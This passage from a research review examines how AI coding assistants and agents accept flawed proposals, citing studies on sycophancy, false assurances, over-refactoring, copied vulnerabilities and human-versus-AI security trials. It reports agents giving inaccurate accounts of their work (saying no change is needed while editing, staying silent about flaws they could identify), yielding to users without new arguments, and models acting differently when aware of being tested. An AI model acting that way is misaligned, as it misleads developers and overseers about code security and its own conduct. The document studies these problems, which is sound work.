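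The effect was also stronger for vulnerabilities that require reasoning about how a program behaves. Changing the description of the author changed the hit rate for these by an average of 17 points, compared with 9 points for vulnerabilities that have a recognisable pattern in the code. The invoicing flaw is probably of the first kind, because the line that reads a company ID looks harmless and the reviewer has to work out where the ID comes from.

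General cues like these differ from the developer's specific claim that the front end already filters the data. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested the effect of false claims about individual protections, using functions from the same collection. They gave the models notes that appeared to come from a code-analysis tool and that falsely described a missing check as present or an existing check as missing. The models could have tested either claim by reading the function.

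False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a follow-up with seven more models, Liu and Gao confirmed that false assurances moved verdicts an average of 16 points more than false warnings did.

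This result complicates the account based on willingness, under which reassuring and alarming statements should move verdicts by similar amounts. Reassurance apparently does more damage because the models don't check it. The invoicing developer also falsely states that something is safe, but the notes came from a tool, so a developer's own claim could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Refactoring after the code is clean

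A coding agent can also accept a poor proposal by carrying it out. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Your Wish Is My Commit* using refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They chose 60 Java codebases that needed little improvement: 50 short solutions to textbook problems and ten highly graded student programs. A simulated developer asked the agent to refactor each codebase ten times in a row, for a total of 3,000 turns across five models.

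The simulated developer is designed to be demanding. It keeps asking for more refactoring but may not name a target, a method or a reason. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a worst case, modelled on people who direct agents without reading the code closely and can't tell when it is good enough.

The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns. The researchers defined six signals to measure what happened in the other 2,546. In the table, an agent "stops" at its first turn without an edit.

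| Signal | What it measures | Model averages, 50 short programs |
|---|---|---|
| Churn before stopping | Lines changed up to the first stop, relative to the original program | 8 to 31 times its size |
| Churn after stopping | Lines changed after the first stop, relative to the original program | 0 to 6.7 times its size |
| Edits despite refusal | Share of turns with a statement that no change is needed in which the agent edits anyway | 4% to 36% |
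| Rollback | Classes or methods that the agent adds and later removes | 1.5 to 13 per program |
| Reimplementation | Classes or methods that disappear and later return | Up to 1.3 per program |
| Recurrence | Share of a turn's changes that affect parts the agent has already changed | 4% to 26% |

Most of the edits did little to improve the code. Complexity and other standard measures of code quality improved mainly after the first request. Later requests improved them only slightly, while the code grew and its classes became more dependent on each other. The agents changed proportionally less code in the larger student programs, between 0.5 and 0.9 times the original size before stopping.

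Claude Opus 4.8 stopped editing the short programs earliest, at about the third request on average. When the requests continued, it resumed and changed more code after stopping than any other model. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus, because a model that stops at the third request has seven more chances to resume. GPT-5.4 never stopped on these programs, so it couldn't resume.

On the student programs, 71.7% of the turns in which Opus seemed to say that no change was needed also contained an edit. Some of these turns may not be contradictions, because the agent may have made a final change and then reported that nothing more was needed. The researchers identified the statements by searching for typical phrases, which they developed from turns without edits. When they tested the search, they counted a match in a turn with an edit as a mistake, but the signal for edits despite refusal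 counts those same matches as contradictions. The churn after stopping avoids this problem because it depends only on the edits.

The behaviour persisted when the assistants used more reasoning effort and when requests were modelled on those of experienced developers. It also appeared in large open-source projects. Jiang and colleagues did not check whether the programs still worked after the edits.

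A request to refactor contains no false belief, and a user who makes it ten times seems to want more edits, so continuing is not as clearly wrong as trusting a company ID from the browser. The more relevant finding for design work is that agents gave up a reasonable refusal without hearing any new argument. They were able to push back, since most of the turns without edits included an explicit refusal, and 61% included a request for a concrete goal. A developer who repeats "just use the ID from the page" might also get an agent to drop its objection, but this experiment did not include such requests.

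### Copying flaws from existing code

The flawed proposal is often already in the codebase. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when the code around their task is insecure. The researchers selected 20 places in well-known C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory-safety mistake, such as leaving out a check that keeps a program within the memory reserved for its data. They removed the code at each place and asked an agent to write it again from a short description. They made two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere was secure and one in which it was not. They then tested the finished program on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

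All five models tested wrote less secure code in the insecure version. On average, the share of implementations that worked and avoided the flaw was 35.4 percentage points lower. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%, although the task was the same.

In a second experiment, three of the models wrote complete web applications in a project that already contained other, unrelated applications. The models did not need the existing code, so its influence was smaller. Compared with a project containing no other applications, insecure existing applications reduced the share of new applications that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4. The flaws spread mainly when the new application allowed the same type of mistake. The experiment included authorisation failures, the group the invoicing flaw belongs to, but they were not among the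 three types that spread most.

Following existing code is usually good practice, and these agents benefited from it when the code was secure. In the C and C++ projects, telling the agents to match the existing style widened the gap between the secure and insecure versions to 39–55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them of good security practice, narrowed it to 11–32 points. In the web applications, the agents also benefited less from secure surrounding code when warned not to copy bugs than when told to follow its style. The warning seems to have made them rely less on all existing code, without making them much better at recognising the insecure parts.

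Most of the C and C++ mistakes are implementation bugs, but design flaws could spread in the same way. If forty kinds of request already accept the company ID sent by the browser, an agent adding another has forty examples to copy. In the web experiment, agents instructed to follow neighbours were influenced more by five neighbours than by one.

### What agents recognise but do not act on

For each vulnerable C or C++ implementation, Sun and colleagues then asked the agent that wrote it (GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra), "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" The agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of these reviews on average. In separate conversations, the agents explained why they had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of the explanations they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project.

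The agents rarely mentioned the vulnerability before they were asked about it. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. A developer who read only the final message would usually have had no reason to suspect a flaw, even though the same agent could often have pointed it out when asked.

These answers are better evidence of ability than the verdicts in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, because the agents had to name the right bug and couldn't succeed just by saying "vulnerable" more often. But the researchers asked only about code that contained the vulnerability, so the results don't measure how many nonexistent bugs the agents would report in sound code.

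The figure of 69.9% also does not prove that the agents knew they were writing vulnerable code. The review question suggested that the code might contain a flaw, and spotting a mistake in finished code is often easier than avoiding it while solving another problem. Some agents may have noticed the flaw and followed the project's conventions anyway, while others may never have considered it. The agents' explanations can't show which happened, because a model's account of its own choices may not describe what caused them.

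If the agents noticed the flaw and kept quiet, they need to put security before consistency and tell the user about conflicts. If they never considered it, they need something that makes them check. Both explanations probably apply in some cases. In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, agents sometimes noted a risk in their own records and still delivered the insecure code. Liu and Gao's preliminary tests also suggest poor judgement. The model they used described the code almost perfectly, but it overlooked problems and sometimes abandoned a correct verdict because of a note.

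Under either explanation, a model's score on a security exam poorly predicts the security of what it builds. Reviewing the finished work could catch many of these flaws, although asking for a review made little difference in the replay experiment. Sun and colleagues also tested only whether the agents could identify the bugs, not whether they would then fix them.

The gap gives some support to the first and third positions on validation. The agents could often answer a question that nobody had asked, as the third position predicts. They also deferred to a flawed plan, as the first predicts, although the plan came from the codebase rather than a person.

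### Sycophancy in the models of late 2026

Newer models appear to give in to users less than older ones did. In a June 2026 system card, the report a company publishes with a new model, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It qualified this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, a term that suggests being too discouraging. If such responses became more common, part of the improvement may be that the model objects more to all ideas, including good ones.

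The clearest independent evidence comes from accounting. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude, estimate account balances for a fictional audit. The company's management had given two reasons why a balance was low, but the documents supported only one, so each case had one correct estimate. A senior partner, a colleague or the client's finance chief then told the model in a message, without evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low.

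No model significantly lowered its estimate when the client asked it to, a change that would have favoured management's figure. Only two models, both open-weight, did so when the partner asked. When models changed their estimates, they mostly made them more cautious. Wang also cites a benchmark of 22 models in which advanced models accepted a false claim from an apparent authority at most 11% of the time, compared with 80% for an older model.

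These results are encouraging, but they may not extend to software design. Auditors have an explicit rule that a client's opinion is not evidence. Wang found that the models behaved alike where such rules were clear and differed where the rules left room for judgement, as they often do in software architecture. The models had also worked out their own estimates before anyone challenged them, whereas an assistant given the invoicing developer's plan at the start of a conversation has not yet produced an answer of its own.

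Small differences in how a test presents the user's view can change its result. The SycEval benchmark reported that models give way more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at the benchmark's two mildest levels of objection, the early objection named a different answer, while the late one only asked whether the model was sure.

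Gupta and colleagues added the missing comparison by testing late objections that also named an answer. In five tests on small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 49 percentage points. When early and late objections both named an answer, three of the five tests reversed SycEval's result, and models gave in less often to the early ones. Wang's challengers never named a figure, so their messages may have been relatively easy to resist. The invoicing developer's proposal may be harder to resist because it names a specific design.

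The placement of routine instructions can also affect how often a model gives way to a user's objection. Benchmarks usually tell the model to answer in a fixed format so that software can grade the replies. When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question, one model gave way 19 points more often and another 8 points less often on the same questions. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, and the effects may differ in larger models. Still, a ranking of models could partly reflect where the benchmark places its formatting instruction.

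Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's inspection of the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the test records, Anthropic's scoring linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

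OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". An assistant that resists a wrong answer in a short quiz may still accept a wrong assumption in the middle of a long design conversation, where nothing suggests that it is being tested and the user just wants the next piece of code.

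## Whether developers with assistants write less secure code

An assistant that accepts flawed proposals does harm only if developers end up with worse software than they would have built alone. Several experiments have compared people with and without an AI assistant. In one early experiment, those with an assistant wrote less secure code. The others found little difference, or a small improvement that could be due to chance. None of the experiments varied how readily the assistant agreed with people, so they provide limited evidence about the effect of validation.

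### Three early experiments

The three oldest experiments used models from OpenAI's Codex family. Codex also powered the first version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Much stronger models have since replaced Codex, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which a small mistake in handling memory can let an attacker read or overwrite data. Half received suggestions from the model code-cushman-001, and the other half worked without AI. Three of the researchers then spent about 22 hours reviewing the programs together by hand.

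The researchers chose 10% as the largest increase in bugs they would tolerate with AI, then tested whether their data could rule out a larger one. Other papers often summarise the result as at most 10% more critical bugs with AI, although 10% was this threshold and not a measured increase. For severe bugs per line of code, the data ruled out a larger increase in functions that compiled (p = .04), but narrowly failed to do so in functions that also passed the basic tests (p = .06). The measured rate per line was lower with AI, by up to 22%.

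Other ways of counting give a different impression.

| Functions that compiled | 29 students without AI | 29 students with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 139 | 204 |
| Severe bugs | 290 | 451 |
| Severe bugs per function | 2.09 | 2.21 |

The students with AI had about 6% more severe bugs per function and 56% more in total, mostly because they produced more functions that compiled. For a company that builds the same features either way, the rate per function matters most. If the company uses the time saved to build more features, it could release more vulnerabilities even if the rate stays the same.

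*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest sign of harm. The 47 participants, mostly students, had two hours to solve short security-related problems. Of these, 33 could query codex-davinci-002 in a separate window, while 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web.

| Task | Secure solutions without AI | Secure solutions with AI |
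|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 43% | 21% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 21% | 3% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 29% | 12% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 50% | 36% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 14% | 21% |

One participant asked the model for encryption code and received a working program that did not return the authentication tag, which reveals whether anyone has tampered with the message. The participant assumed from this that the tag was unnecessary. The omission had the same effect as a statement that the tag did not matter, even though the model had not approved any idea of the participant's.

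The evidence for harm is weaker than the phrase "significantly less secure" in the paper's summary implies. Simple comparisons found significant differences in particular mistakes. But when the researchers ran a regression for each task that accounted for security training, student status and programming experience, no effect of AI access was significant after correction for multiple tests. With all the tasks combined, access to AI roughly halved the odds of a secure solution (p = .056). The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of the no-AI group whose code let a user's input run as a database command, with 7% in the text and 21% in the results table.

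In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), Asare, Asokan and Nagappan had 25 people, mostly graduate students, write two C programs, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. They told everyone to write secure code and scored each program by the percentage of possible vulnerabilities it avoided. On the easier program, a sign-in function, the median score was 81.8% both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, which processed a file of transactions, it was 54.2% with Copilot and 41.7% without.

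That difference could easily be chance (p = .36). Among the 17 people who produced two working programs, eight did better with Copilot and nine without it. Asare and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people facing a hard problem may settle for any solution that works, while Copilot's suggestions remain as secure as they are on easier problems.

### Why the early results differ

Asare and colleagues think the three studies' results differ mainly because each study tested a different tool. The studies also differed in most other ways.

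| | Sandoval and colleagues | Perry and colleagues | Asare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | code-cushman-001 | codex-davinci-002 | Copilot, based on Codex |
| Participants | 29 with AI, 29 without | 33 with AI, 14 without | 25, each with and without AI |
| Task | One program with 11 functions to write | Five short problems | Two programs |
| Language | C | Python, JavaScript and C | C |
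| Time | Two weeks | Two hours in total | One hour per program |
| Main measure | Severe bugs per line of code | Whether each solution was secure | Share of possible vulnerabilities avoided |

The choice of language probably explains part of the contrast. Perry and colleagues found signs of harm on every task except the one in C, the language used in the other two studies. Their participants struggled to get C code from the model, which often produced JavaScript or Go instead. Nobody copied its answer to that task directly, so the model had less chance to make their code less secure.

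The type of task matters too. Encryption depends on choosing a suitable method, so one bad suggestion can make the whole solution insecure. A long C program contains many small mistakes, and in the shopping-list experiment most of them came from people. The students with AI wrote about 60% of their code themselves and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the model's code was about as buggy as theirs. The assistant may also have replaced web searches that would have served people better. In Perry and colleagues' folder task, people who wrote secure solutions tended to know the right technique already or to find it on the web.

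Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. In a group of 14, one person's solution changes the result by seven percentage points. Experiments this small would often disagree even if AI had the same effect in all of them. Larger samples have not resolved the disagreement either. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) describes the findings on AI-assisted coding as fragmented and varying considerably between study designs.

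### A larger trial with Gemini

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. The researchers recruited freelance developers through Upwork and analysed data from 159 of them in three equal groups. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and the third used the paid version, Gemini Advanced. Participants wrote parts of a Python web application in which users register, sign in, and add or delete links to websites. The researchers asked all participants to pay attention to security. The work took an average of 144 minutes.

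Of the 159 solutions, 138 worked. The researchers checked these for five kinds of vulnerability and gave each solution one point for every kind it avoided. The table shows the share of working solutions with each vulnerability.

| Vulnerability | What can go wrong | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | A thief can recover passwords from a stolen database | 40% | 17% | 20% |
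| SQL injection | A user's input runs as a database command | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's input runs as code in someone's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) | Another website sends requests in a signed-in user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | The server accepts input without checking it properly | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Mean score out of 5** | | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

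The odds of avoiding a vulnerability were an estimated 54% higher with the paid version than with no AI (p = .025), but the difference was not significant after correction for comparing three groups (p = .065). The free version did not differ significantly from either the paid version or no AI. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that Gemini did not make these developers' code much less secure, but it does not establish whether Gemini made the code somewhat more secure.

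Password storage improved the most, but hardly anyone prevented CSRF. In such an attack, a signed-in user visits a malicious website that makes their browser send a request to delete their saved links. The browser automatically includes the user's sign-in cookie, so the server treats the request as genuine. A common defence is for the application's own forms to include a secret value that the malicious website cannot supply. Only four participants reported doing anything about CSRF, and none described it as a difficulty. The general request to pay attention to security evidently did not make participants think of an attack they may not have known about, and Gemini did not make up for this.

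Some participants reported that Gemini left out protections even for passwords. The code in its first answers to one developer stored them as plain text. Another developer used the wrong notation for passing values safely to the database and changed Gemini's correct version to match. The developer later discovered the mistake: "turns out I was wrong and Gemini was correct".

Jost and colleagues emphasise that programming experience improved security and conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace it. They report conflicting figures for the effect of experience. One sentence gives an odds ratio of 1.43 per standard deviation of experience (about five years), but the results table gives 1.23, and a later sentence in the same paragraph reports a 23% increase in the odds. The smaller figure therefore seems more likely to be correct.

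Both figures are below the estimate of 1.54 for paid Gemini. The estimate for experience was significant and the estimate for Gemini was not, partly because the estimate for experience is more precise and the researchers tested it without correcting for multiple comparisons. The trial does not show that five years of experience improves security more than paid Gemini does.

Exclusions weaken the estimates for Gemini. The researchers excluded 30 people for not following the rules on AI use: 14 from the free group, nine from the paid group and seven from the group without AI. They also left out solutions that did not work: 12 in the free group, three in the paid group and six in the group without AI. If the excluded people tended to be weaker programmers, the free group's average could look better than it should.

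Gemini may have helped people with no security background most. Their average score was 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with the paid version, compared with 1.81 and 2.00 among people with some security experience. Jost and colleagues suggest that people who knew less may have relied more directly on Gemini. If so, this helped them because Gemini's advice was better than what they would have done alone. However, the comparison involves only about 20 to 30 people in each group.

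### Copilot and professional developers

Assistants can also make it easier to write working code without making that code secure. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues studied 44 professional developers in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026). Each developer completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without any AI, and knew that the researchers would evaluate security.

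In one task, participants set up an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone produced working code, and Copilot reduced the average time from 26 to 14 minutes. In the other, harder task, participants had to let a desktop application count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, a system that gives applications limited access to an account without the user's password. Only 10 of 22 people managed this without Copilot, compared with 20 of 22 with it.

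No implementation was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Nobody's encrypted connection checked that the certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another website could have impersonated that server. Nineteen participants without Copilot and 18 with it either allowed an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify a standard. In the Gmail task, every program in both groups lacked the state parameter, a value that protects against CSRF. Nearly everyone in the Gemini trial also overlooked this type of attack.

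Nobody wrote fully secure code, so the number of people who did is a poor way to compare the groups. An assistant could prevent several mistakes and still leave everyone with at least one. Counts of individual mistakes are more informative, and they show only small differences. However, they don't reflect that twice as many people got the Gmail application working with Copilot. This matters because an insecure program is more likely to reach users if it runs.

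Safe defaults helped prevent one serious mistake in both groups. Java's standard settings reject certificates that no trusted authority has issued, and most participants left these settings alone. Two people without Copilot and one with it replaced them with code that accepted any certificate. Nobody took the extra step required to check the server's name.

Most participants did not mention security in their prompts to Copilot. Only seven did, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer to that participant contained code that accepted every certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. Copilot corrected the code when the participant asked it to check again for security.

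Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to the saved conversations of 38 participants. Copilot corrected the choice of encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing name check in 42%. It recommended adding the name check in 45% of the remaining cases. It did not mention the missing state parameter, so asking for a review does not help with problems the assistant fails to recognise.

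### A pilot study of repairing vulnerabilities

Writing new code gives an assistant little to agree with, but a developer repairing code has to decide whether a change has solved the problem, and an assistant could wrongly agree that it has. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure "fake fixes", which are changes that pass the visible tests but leave the security flaw in place. The experiment detects them with hidden tests that try other ways of exploiting the same flaw.

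The researchers expected developers to produce more fake fixes with AI, but in a pilot with eight doctoral students, there were two fake fixes without AI and none with it. The numbers are tiny, as the students submitted only 16 repairs with the help of gpt-4o-mini and 16 without AI. Eight of the repairs with AI were both working and secure, compared with seven of those without. The average time was 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without, but the comparison is unclear because many attempts reached the 20-minute limit.

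The pilot mainly served to prepare for a larger experiment with 60 freelance developers, and its results do not show whether AI increases or reduces fake fixes. Several students said that they knew little about the databases or vulnerabilities involved and trusted the assistant without much checking. That trust did no visible harm in this small sample, but it could if the advice were worse. Biolo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues gave participants a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, an outdated function for hashing passwords. Participants still over-relied on it despite warnings and changes to the prompts.

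### What comparisons with and without AI can show

An assistant supplies code and knowledge, saves time, replaces some web searches and may approve the developer's ideas. A comparison with a no-AI control measures the combined effect of these changes. It can show whether an assistant makes developers' code more or less secure overall, but not how much of the difference comes from validation.

In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 projects contain a serious flaw when developers work alone. An assistant's knowledge prevents 15 of these flaws. But in 10 of the other 60 projects, developers keep flawed ideas they would otherwise have dropped, because the assistant agrees with them.

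| What developers use | Projects with a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 |
| An agreeable assistant | 35 |
| An equally knowledgeable assistant that does not endorse bad ideas | 25 |

An experiment comparing the first two rows would correctly show that the assistant prevents five flaws, but it would miss the ten flaws that agreement causes. An experiment can also show harm that agreement did not cause. If a weak model supplies bad encryption code, users may produce insecure programs even though the model never comments on their ideas. To separate the effects, researchers would need to test all three conditions together. The debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues had no group without AI.

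The early experiments are especially weak evidence about validation because the Codex models continued whatever text or code the user had written, rather than holding conversations as current assistants do. Perry and colleagues describe training on human comparisons as an additional step in newer assistants such as ChatGPT, and this training is the main suspected cause of sycophancy.

Even a model that only continues code can reinforce a mistake. Sandoval and colleagues traced one common bug in which the shopping list stored the memory address of an item's name instead of its own copy. If the program later reused that memory, the list would no longer hold the right name. According to their records, of the 24 students with AI whose final program had this bug, seven had written it before the model suggested it. The model then suggested the same bug to five of the seven, and four accepted at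 least one suggestion. It is not known whether these students would have corrected the bug without the suggestions.

Most of these experiments also gave participants little opportunity to propose an architecture. The researchers supplied function definitions for the shopping list study, helper functions for the Copilot study by Asare and colleagues, and an application skeleton for the study with professionals. Participants therefore made fewer of the design decisions that an assistant might wrongly endorse.

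In the Gemini trial, a server that trusted an ID sent by the browser could let one user delete another's saved links, a flaw similar to the invoicing one. But none of the five vulnerability classes specifically covered who may access or change which data, so a participant could have earned all five points and still made this mistake.

None of these experiments used a coding agent either. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out that an agent can deliver a whole application, choosing how to handle sign-in, input checks and outside software, and that often no person reads the relevant code. The agent's choices include the design decisions that earlier experiments fixed in advance. Newer studies do not fill this gap if every participant uses AI, as in the training experiment by Kharma and colleagues.

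A fair control group without AI is also becoming harder to arrange. Only one of the 159 developers in the Gemini trial reported not commonly using any AI tool, and 34 of the 47 people in the no-AI group whose solutions worked said they would have liked an AI's help. A ban may leave developers who usually use AI slower or less careful than those who are used to working without it. In that case, the trial measures the effect of taking the tool away, which is not quite the same as the effect of never having had it.

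### Confidence in insecure code

Insecure code alone is weak evidence that validation is harmful, because bad suggestions or a lack of knowledge or time can also cause it. False confidence is more relevant, because the case against validation depends on it.

Perry and colleagues found the strongest evidence of this. People with AI wrote secure solutions less often than people without it on four of the five tasks, but on all five they rated their own solutions more secure on average. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating of its security was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without. Judging from the results table, though, this comparison includes about 17 people with AI and only two without.

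The later studies do not clearly confirm the effect. In the Gemini trial, participants rated the security of their solutions on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with the free version and 5.48 with the paid version. Their actual scores rose in the same order, so the AI users may have had slightly more reason to be confident. Developers were overconfident even without AI, since all three groups rated themselves well above the middle of the scale while their working solutions avoided only about two of the five vulnerabilities on average.

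The professionals in the Copilot study were overconfident too. Eight of the 44 disagreed that their solution was secure after the tasks they did without Copilot, compared with three after the tasks they did with it. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these judgements. Many people without Copilot had failed to get the Gmail application working, which could have lowered their confidence for reasons unrelated to security.

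Participants' comments suggest that developers trust an assistant's code for reasons other than the assistant agreeing with them. One person in Perry and colleagues' experiment trusted the model because "it used library functions". In the Gemini trial, some mentioned Google's reputation, and one reasoned that a paid version must produce good code. Working code could also reassure a developer, even if the assistant never praised their ideas. An approving assistant might increase this confidence further, but none of these experiments measured how much.

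How confidence affected checking is also uncertain. In Perry and colleagues' folder task, people with insecure solutions rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 on average, while those with secure solutions rated it at 1.5. But only about four people with AI solved that task securely, and people who knew more about security may have both trusted the AI less and written better code. Trust also does not always replace checking; in the Gemini trial, 41 participants said they trusted its suggestions because they could verify them with their own knowledge or other sources.

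Developers can also leave code insecure after they suspect a problem and the assistant confirms it. One professional in the Copilot study got the Gmail application working and then asked Copilot to review it for security. Copilot recommended storing credentials in encrypted files or a secure vault, which would have addressed one of the program's weaknesses. The developer ended the task without making the change.

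## Whether design review catches what an assistant has endorsed

A flawed design that an assistant has approved still has to pass review by the developer's colleagues. That review may now matter more, because developers who work with assistants seem to leave security until later. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 software engineers, found that they were shifting their thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it.

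### How an approval enters the review

In an architecture review, colleagues examine a plan for weaknesses, ideally before anyone builds it. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a common method for reviewing security. Developers, architects and security specialists start from a data flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system and the data that moves between them. At each point in the diagram, they use STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat, to suggest what an attacker could do. Then they decide which threats are real.

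The invoicing diagram would have an arrow carrying the company ID from the browser to the server. One of the STRIDE categories is tampering, so someone should ask whether a customer could change that ID, which the developer never thought to ask. However, the method can't guarantee that a team has found every threat, and it takes a lot of time.

Reviewers may also read an architecture decision record, a short text file that is stored with the code and explains one decision. A record for the invoicing service might look like this.

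| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The server uses the company ID that the browser sends |
| Reason | The front end already filters by company, and a lookup would slow down each request |
| Alternative | Take the company from the session record (rejected as slower) |
| Checks | An AI assistant reviewed the design and found no problems |

The last row mentions the assistant's approval, but an assistant can also influence a record that doesn't mention it. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers at a software conference in July 2026. Several participants named writing decision records as one of their most common and least controversial uses of AI. If the assistant that approved a plan also drafts the record, it can supply polished reasons for a decision that the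 developer made without them.

Participants also use these records as memory for coding agents, which otherwise forget earlier decisions between sessions. An agent that reads the invoicing record would treat the browser's ID as settled policy, much as agents in the experiment by Sun and colleagues copied flaws from existing code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a proposal for review by several cooperating agents, similarly warns that if an author accepts a wrong AI-written description of a change, later agents may summarise the change wrongly and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

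Sometimes an assistant implements a design decision before anyone has reviewed it. One participant in the conference discussion described how Claude agreed that a component should become a separate service and then, after a short exchange, carried out the split. The participant was enthusiastic, and the split may well have been right. But colleagues who first see such a change as finished code are likely to check the implementation and may not ask whether the change was a good idea.

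### Bias in design and review before assistants

Architects had trouble judging their own ideas long before AI assistants existed. Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, reviewed 67 articles on bias in software work. The most studied biases were anchoring (27 articles), which means staying too close to the first idea or piece of information, and confirmation bias (25). These counts reflect researchers' interests, so they don't show how often bias spoils a design. An anchored architect keeps the first solution that came to mind even when it needs to change. One with confirmation bias might be convinced that every system should consist of many small services, and find reasons to build one that way where it doesn't fit. *The Influence of Cognitive Biases on Architectural Technical Debt* (2023) lists both among the biases most relevant to architects.

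Reviewers can also influence each other. Scientific reviewers usually judge a paper separately at first, but code review tools show every comment to the other reviewers as soon as someone writes it. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether this distorts later reviews. They asked 85 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a code change. Some saw an existing comment about one bug, and others saw no comment. The change also contained a second bug of the same type and a third of a different type. The researchers expected the comment to help people find the second bug and distract them from the third.

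In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, developers who had seen a review comment about a missing check for an empty value, a bug reviewers rarely look for, were much more likely to find another case of it. Comments made no detectable difference for the other three bugs, and they did not make people overlook bugs of a different type. The researchers concluded that existing comments work as reminders, and that reviewing together may be better than reviewing separately.

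If an assistant's warning about editable browser data were included in the decision record, it could remind reviewers of a check they might otherwise skip. But the comments in this experiment all pointed out bugs. The experiment did not test a note saying that a design has no problems, which would give reviewers some reason to stop looking without suggesting anything to check.

### A workshop against bias

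In *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025) tested whether architects can learn to question their own designs. They recruited pairs of people who had worked on the same system. Eight pairs were students discussing university projects, and eight were practitioners discussing industrial systems. Both partners first explained the architecture. One partner, chosen at random, then attended a workshop of about an hour while the other took a break.

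The workshop explained how bias affects architects and taught three habits: list several solutions, name at least one drawback of each, and name at least one risk. Participants practised on a fictional system with a researcher's help. Later, each partner separately thought aloud while looking for problems in their own system and proposing improvements. A researcher who did not know which of them had attended the workshop marked signs of anchoring, confirmation bias and optimism bias, which is overestimating the chance that things will go well. For example, the researcher counted "Django would be the best choice" as anchoring when the speaker gave no facts or alternatives.

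The group averages below come from the figures that Borowa and colleagues published for each pair.

| Average per person | Practitioners, no workshop | Practitioners, workshop | Students, no workshop | Students, workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of anchoring | 6.4 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Signs of confirmation bias | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Signs of optimism bias | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All signs of bias | 15.8 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
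| Share of arguments that were biased | 51% | 28% | 49% | 18% |

Across both groups, the average number of signs fell from 10.5 to 6.3 (p = .011). The decreases in anchoring and optimism bias were significant, but the decrease in confirmation bias, which an agreeable assistant reinforces most directly, was not (p = .21).

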